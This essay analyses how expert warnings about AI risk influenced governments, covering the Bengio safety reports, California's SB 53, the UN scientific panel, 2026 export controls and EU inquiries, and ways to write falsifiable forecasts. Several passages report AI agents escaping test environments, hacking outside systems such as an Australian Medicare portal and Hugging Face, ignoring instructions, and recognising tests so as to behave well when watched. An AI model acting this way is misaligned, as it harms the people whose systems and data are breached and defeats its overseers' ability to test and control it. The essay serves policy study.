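In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the participating countries agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. Michelle Donelan, then the technology minister, said in a government press release that she had commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. His team timed each edition for a summit. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, just before the Delhi summit.

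According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a member of an advisory panel for the second edition. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content.

The first edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and damage to whole systems, such as the labor market. A year later the experts concluded that AI had improved faster than many of them had expected. They wrote that the evidence for several of the risks had grown substantially, and that methods for managing them were improving but still insufficient. As Inside Privacy points out, the experts did not propose a remedy, because their task was to summarize the evidence.

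The summits did not turn the evidence into binding rules. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that an overly restrictive approach would paralyze a promising technology, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. The United States also declined to back the second edition, while Britain, China and the European Union supported it. The series is hard to rate on the scale used here because its reports make no recommendations for governments to adopt or refuse. There is better evidence of its use in a state legislature. In September 2025, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) relied on the first edition to explain AI risks to legislators about to vote on a safety bill. This shows that the report reached lawmakers but not that it changed the bill, which owed much more to a report that California's governor had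 ordered.

### California's report and SB 53

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He asked for that analysis from a group of experts led by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and former state supreme court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar.

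In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It warned that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the dangers of their models and could keep that knowledge to themselves, as the tobacco industry had done with its own research on smoking. Its main remedy was transparency. It recommended that companies explain how they assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents to the government. It also recommended that the state be able to change which companies the rules covered as the technology changed.

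Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. As introduced in early 2025, it protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, a few weeks after the experts reported, he added the transparency and incident rules. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| New regulator | A board that could change which models the law covered | None, but the state's technology department recommends changes to the legislature each year |
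| Main duty of large developers | Take precautions before training and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and publish risk assessments for new models |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required, but developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |

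There is good evidence that the experts influenced the law. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and matched the recommendations to sections of the bill. Newsom also linked the two in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). He had commissioned the report and had a reason to praise it, so Wiener's July change to the bill is stronger evidence. The report reached step 4, law or budget.

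The report may have mattered less than the lower cost of complying. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first offense would have been at least $10 million for a model whose costs were mostly computing. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Legislators made that cut to win over opponents, and also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the strictest rules from $100 million to $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the new bill as writing the companies' own voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic supported it. Newsom might have signed the weaker bill without any report, but he had publicly demanded scientific evidence, and the report let him sign without appearing to reverse himself.

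The law took effect in January 2026. Developers now have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. One of the late amendments narrowed some types of incident to those that cause harm. Losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. An agent that broke into an outside computer system without hurting anyone would probably not meet that definition, though this was the kind of incident that alarmed governments in 2026. The emergency office must publish its first summary of incidents by January 1, 2027, which will show how much the rule captures.

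### The United Nations: an advisory body and a scientific panel

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary advisory body on AI in 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, warned that a few countries were making the rules for a technology that would affect everyone. It found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Its recommendations included a scientific panel, a regular meeting of all governments, and a fund to help poorer countries.

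UN members agreed to the first two proposals in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the General Assembly created both by consensus on August 26, 2025. The United Nations says the panel builds directly on the advisory body's recommendations, and the two are similar enough to make that credible. But diplomats were negotiating the compact while the advisers were working, so the advisers may partly have been writing down an agreement that was already taking shape. The cheap proposals did best, and Guterres was still asking for the fund in November 2026.

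The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. They wrote a preliminary report in about a month and a half and published it on July 1, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel warned that AI was improving much faster than methods for controlling it, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, would follow their instructions, and noted growing evidence of agents that had not. The panel could not have known of one such case. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

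Some of what the panel reported can be checked soon. One study it cited found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents should be able to handle tasks between 3.3 and 8 times as long after a year, because

$$2^{12/7}\approx 3.3 \quad\text{and}\quad 2^{12/4}=8.$$

This is a reasonable interim test of the claim that AI is improving quickly, but a poor test of the claim about catastrophe, since more capable agents could prove safer or more dangerous. The panel gave no measure or date for its warning about catastrophe.

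It also made no recommendations. At the launch, according to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said that proposing policies would politicize the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that governments would meet in Geneva the following week to decide what to do. But the Geneva meeting was not intended to produce a treaty, according to Gulf Daily News, and the Dialogue has no power to regulate. The panel therefore resembles the climate panel more than the expert groups of the Montreal Protocol, which report to governments that can vote to tighten the rules. The panel's first full report is due in 2027.

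### What governments did after events in 2026

On the day of the launch, an Al Jazeera journalist asked the chairs why they had not proposed an international body to examine new AI models before release. He pointed out that the American government had recently taken two models off the market and allowed them back only the night before.

That episode began in April, when Anthropic restricted its new Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. On June 9 the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

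In an executive order that month, Trump had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the result was a licensing system in practice. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reported that officials were withholding the details, so outsiders cannot easily judge how the system works.

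Gladstone had proposed export controls and government oversight of advanced models more than two years earlier. The administration's controls applied to finished models rather than the supplies needed to build them, and it acted without the new agency that Gladstone wanted. There is no sign that officials consulted the report the way senators consulted the Hart–Rudman report after September 11. The hacking ability of the new models in 2026 is enough to explain the controls. In September Trump brought AI executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Gladstone had specifically called that approach inadequate.

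The European Commission responded to news that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

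The Commission could move quickly because it already had the legal power. Since August 2 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act exempts research and so doesn't cover companies' internal tests. The act has roots in an earlier commissioned report, the 2019 ethical guidelines of an expert group on AI that the Commission appointed in 2018. Those guidelines appear in the act's preamble. Legislators added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The experts influenced the law's principles, but ChatGPT's launch did more to bring about the powers the Commission is now preparing to use.

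The Australian government had no comparable law to apply. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government was planning tougher rules. The prime minister called the direct effects of the breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". He was also angry about the delay in telling the government. A legal duty to report such incidents promptly would have addressed this, and California's experts had recommended one for their own state a year earlier.

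Events did not always bring faster action than reports. California had a law three months after its experts reported, while the Commerce Department acted about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The American and European officials acted against particular companies under powers they already had, and the Commerce Department's restrictions lasted less than three weeks. California's SB 53 took a year of argument after the veto, but it applies to every large developer and will remain in force after people have forgotten any particular event.

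### Guterres's deadline and the new Congress

On November 23, 2026, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. He called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he repeated the appeal at the Security Council and called for common baselines for the most advanced systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

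Guterres offered a remedy, something the panel could not do. He has more support than he would have had a few years ago. At the UN's annual gathering in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Thirty-two countries and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of the most advanced models. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call.

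The proposal is modest, however. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, described it as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or regulation. Many countries have little to build on. Gill said the poorest have six teams that respond to computer incidents, while rich countries have 500. The organizers planned no negotiated outcome and excluded military uses of AI from the discussions. The United States sent a senior diplomat, while China was expected to send experts.

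Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Tama's research suggests that a proposal does better with a champion in office, and the next secretary-general may have other priorities. The schedule helps, though, because the second Global Dialogue is due in New York in 2027, the panel is to publish its full report that year, and governments will review the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September. A voluntary framework by the end of 2027 seems possible. Independent oversight of American and Chinese companies seems much less likely, because it would need the consent of governments that have not offered it.

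The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Those could force the administration to explain its testing framework even if no bill passes. Transformer (November 2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.

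Members of Congress who want a national law have several drafts to start from. SB 53 is the easiest to copy, since the largest developers already have to comply with it and a federal version would cost them little more. Gladstone's licensing agency would cost the industry far more and has no obvious sponsor. Congress could also write the Commerce Department's informal reviews into law, which would give companies clearer rules that courts could enforce. The annual defense act, which carried the proposals of Schmidt's commission, might be the easiest route for any of these, because a president who dislikes one section would have to veto the whole act, including the military's budget plans.

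## How to warn governments about AI: proposals and objections

Most official warnings about AI have included no date or measure, and several have included no remedy. Researchers and campaigners have proposed better ways to write and deliver them, but nearly every proposal has a serious drawback.

### Dated and conditional warnings

Forecasters can make a warning falsifiable by giving a date. The AI Futures Project, a research group, did this in its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and has revised its dates several times since. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, a former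 OpenAI researcher and the member of the group who expected this soonest, gave it only even odds of happening before 2029.

Their main reason was a report on Anthropic that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published on November 5. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, looking at internal data and interviewing employees, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen by about 29 points a year, compared with 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. They guessed that AI's own contribution to the research explained about 80 percent of the extra speed. AI alone would then have raised the pace to

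$$1+0.8\times(1.9-1)\approx 1.7$$

times the old one. The forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions.

Predictions with dates can be checked, and the group has checked its own. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the speed they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They had expected AI to solve 85 percent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. They had expected OpenAI's annual revenue to reach $18 billion, and it was about $20 billion.

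But frequent revisions can make forecasters look unreliable. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the AI 2027 forecasters had to correct news reports in January 2026 that said they had once been confident in a 2027 date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for AI that could replace software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. People tend to remember the central date and forget the range around it, as they did with the Academy's ozone estimates.

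The forecast also assumes that nobody slows down. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters can attribute the miss to the slowdown, while their critics can say the forecast was wrong. Forecasters should avoid this version of the preparedness paradox by saying in advance how large a slowdown would excuse a miss.

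Conditional warnings do not need to say when a danger will arrive. They set out a step, agreed in advance, that the company or the government should take once a model can do a particular dangerous thing in a test, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing such risks in 2025, and many of these plans work this way.

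However, someone still has to measure the ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The right threshold is also unclear. One common measure is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long those tasks would have to be before AI could replace programmers. A conditional warning also gives a minister little idea whether to start preparing this year, so it works better alongside a rough date than in place of one.

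### What a missed date costs

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, has said that AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing new systems and the world does not end. Few of the best-known warnings named a date that has passed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can fairly call him wrong before 2043. Leaving out the date does not seem to protect a warning from this complaint.

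Research on weather warnings and similar decisions offers better evidence on false alarms. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which they could risk losing 100 tokens or pay to avoid the risk. Avoiding it cost 75 tokens for half of them and 25 for the rest. Some students saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both and some saw neither. At the 75-token price, most students took the risk by default, so the test of a warning was whether they would pay in the dangerous rounds. Students who saw the probability paid in 88 percent of those rounds, and students who saw only a recommendation paid in 62 percent.

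False alarms reduced compliance in both groups, but more when students had only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each earlier false alarm cut the odds of following advice to depart from the default by about 9 percent with a recommendation alone and about 5 percent with a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, found much the same when 354 participants decided whether to salt icy roads. People followed the advice less when 68 percent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64 percent were, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Slightly reducing false alarms did not help significantly, but adding a probability did.

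Evidence from real disasters is mixed on whether false alarms weaken later warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that people in the southeastern United States thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and that the actual share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they took shelter. Missed disasters may damage trust more than false alarms do. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano justified although the feared eruption did not follow, while officials who failed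 to warn people before other eruptions faced lasting criticism.

These studies concern warnings that people receive again and again. AI warnings are rarer, so one miss may count for more. Suppose a minister thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. When a reliable forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance, it happens 60 percent of the time, but when an alarmist does so, it happens 10 percent of the time. If the date passes quietly, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50 percent to

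$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.9}\approx 31\ \text{percent}.$$

After a second miss, the probability that the forecaster is reliable is about 16 percent. If the forecaster had called the event certain, a single miss would have ruled out reliability. The figures are invented, but they show that a forecaster who states a probability loses less credibility after a miss than one who claims certainty, but still loses some. They also suggest that a warner should not issue many warnings at once that give dates for different harms.

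### How much evidence to wait for

Bengio and colleagues describe an *evidence dilemma*. AI is improving quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy against it. They wanted more research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. Such evidence can affect which policy governments choose as well as when they act. For example, someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon still has to buy materials, so checks on the sellers might work better than limits on the AI.

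Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that demands for evidence can be used to delay action. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies made such demands for decades. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues added that companies hold much of the evidence about AI and choose what to release, and that researchers mostly study the harms that are easiest to measure.

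Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or admit outside assessors. These rules produce the missing evidence, so weak evidence is a reason to adopt them soon. The paper lists 15 such measures and judged in February 2025 that the European Union had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had adopted one each.

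The historical examples are selective because the tobacco and climate warnings were right, whereas waiting for more evidence before vaccinating against swine flu in 1976 would have been sensible. Process rules can also replace a remedy, much as the Readiness Board reassured Hancock before Covid-19. A government that collects incident reports needs to decide beforehand what number or kind of incident would make it act differently.

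The two camps agree more than their dispute suggests. In 2025 Bommasani's group recommended testing before release, public disclosure by large companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. Most of these measures overlap with Casper's list. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries also asked governments to set up developer reporting that generates evidence. The remaining disagreement is mainly about when governments should restrict what companies can build or release.

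### Extinction, jobs or security

Campaigners often advise experts to talk less about extinction and more about harms that people can picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this advice on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

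Messages about jobs did best overall. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least. Messages about weapons had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of the six themes.

The method shows which message beats another, but people might not act on the winning message. In the researchers' focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue. The study tested only three messages per theme, and one unpopular message made the average for mental health much lower. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, so an independent replication would be useful. A different survey is consistent with their results. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate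 campaigner, reports that Anthropic found 64 percent of people were worried about job losses and 27 percent about AI that turns against its users.

These surveys measured the public's reactions, and officials who receive a commissioned warning may react differently. Schmidt's commission got many of its proposals into law by talking about security and China. Experts who fear losing control of AI but campaign about children because that message is more popular may get a law on children's chatbots that does nothing about their main concern. They would do better to use jobs or children to explain why AI policy matters, then state the danger they want the government to address.

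### Who delivers the warning

Companies that sell AI give some of the best-informed warnings, because they see their models before anyone else. But they may gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, or from the impression that their products are extremely powerful. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped unilateral commitments to pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026).

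The statement gives officials a reason to distrust the messenger, but the warning could still be true. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its executives' statements. Anthropic is giving something up by delaying training of its next model, whereas OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace without committing to specific measures, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

An outside evaluator with access to a company's data can separate the evidence from the company's interests. METR did this at Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version omits the specific evidence for that conclusion, according to 凤凰网. A minister therefore has to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

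Independent forecasters have no product to sell, but they usually reach officials only occasionally. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. Six weeks later his group brought its forecast forward to 2027. Senators who relied on the figures published at the time of the hearing would now have outdated information. The ozone treaty avoids this problem by scheduling its reviews.

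Warnings from technical experts may also need a public hearing before people accept the remedy. In the 1970s biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and their recommendations became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how a local board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, met twice a week that autumn to question scientists from Harvard and MIT. The city then adopted stricter rules than the federal guidelines and still became a center of the biotechnology industry. The process took months, which is acceptable for laboratory rules but may be too slow for AI if forecasts for 2027 are right.

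### Rewriting a vague warning

Take an invented warning of a familiar kind: "AI that improves itself could soon escape human control, and governments must act before it is too late." A minister cannot tell when to expect this, what would show that it was wrong, or whose job it is. An adviser could write this instead:

> There is about a 50 percent chance that by December 31, 2027, at least one company will be improving its AI three times as fast as leading companies did before October 2025. That means a gain of 45 points a year on METR's index, compared with about 15 then and 29 at Anthropic now. At that speed, outside testers may not finish checking one model before the company replaces it. We will raise our estimate to about 75 percent if a leading company gains 18 points between January 1 and June 30, 2027, and lower it to about 20 percent if none does. The Secretary of Commerce should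 be responsible for this problem. By February 1, the secretary should ask every leading developer for the kind of data Anthropic gave METR, updated quarterly. The request should lapse after a year unless the secretary renews it.

The quantity and date make the warning falsifiable, and the June figure is the interim test. The probabilities are invented, but they have to fit together. Suppose a company would pass the June test 80 percent of the time if the warning is right and 25 percent of the time if it is wrong. Starting from 50 percent, a pass raises the estimate to

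$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.25}\approx 76\ \text{percent},$$

and a failure lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.75), or about 21 percent. An adviser who cannot say how a test would change the estimate has probably chosen a poor test.

The Commerce Department could plausibly take charge of the proposal because it used its export powers against new models in June 2026. The first step costs little, and officials can end it by letting it lapse. It also separates the decision to gather data from any decision to restrict AI, which Sencer's swine flu plan did not do for its own decisions.

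The rewritten warning still has weak points. METR recalculated the acceleration using different assumptions about how hard each test question was, and got results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Unless the adviser chooses a method now, both sides could claim in June that they were right. Companies might also refuse the request, and faster improvement is not itself a harm. A second measure should therefore count incidents in which AI agents ignored limits on what they could do. California's first summary of reported incidents could provide a starting point, though its narrow definitions will miss some incidents.

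The wording also omits the claim that AI is causing the acceleration, because METR could only guess at how much AI contributes. That makes the warning easier to check but less alarming. The original sentence was about losing control, and no current measure would let a minister judge how close that is.

### Where AI differs from earlier cases

Nobody has an agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. By contrast, scientists who disagreed about CFCs still accepted the same measurements of ozone, and in 1999 anyone could see whether a payroll system had failed. Choosing a number for AI anyway can lead people to mistake it for a point of no return. The climate campaigner recalls that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming this way, though scientists had never claimed it was one. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost.

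Rivalry between states makes it harder for governments to act on an AI warning. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Both sides understood the danger, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. Governments now hear that slowing AI would give a rival the lead. Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement, and they think China could probably steal the methods for building a superhuman researcher. AI is easier to govern than the climate in one respect, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, just as only a few made CFCs.

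There is also no settled remedy for the risks from AI, whereas programmers knew how to correct a two-digit year and chemists thought they could replace most CFCs within about five years. Lifland and colleagues recommend a pause because they believe companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A pause would give researchers time to find a remedy, but ministers would have to decide how long to wait and what finding would end it. Christiano gives a timeframe, but he calls a takeover possible rather than certain, so a 2027 without one would not prove him wrong.

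Finally, the harm may come without a smaller one first. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. Even when a sign appears, people can explain it away. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, some commentators said it was only a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, according to the climate campaigner's essay. An interim test is informative only if the danger would show up in it. A model that can recognize a test may behave well until people rely on it, so a test without problems is weaker evidence that such a model is safe than the lack of problems in 1999 was for payroll software.
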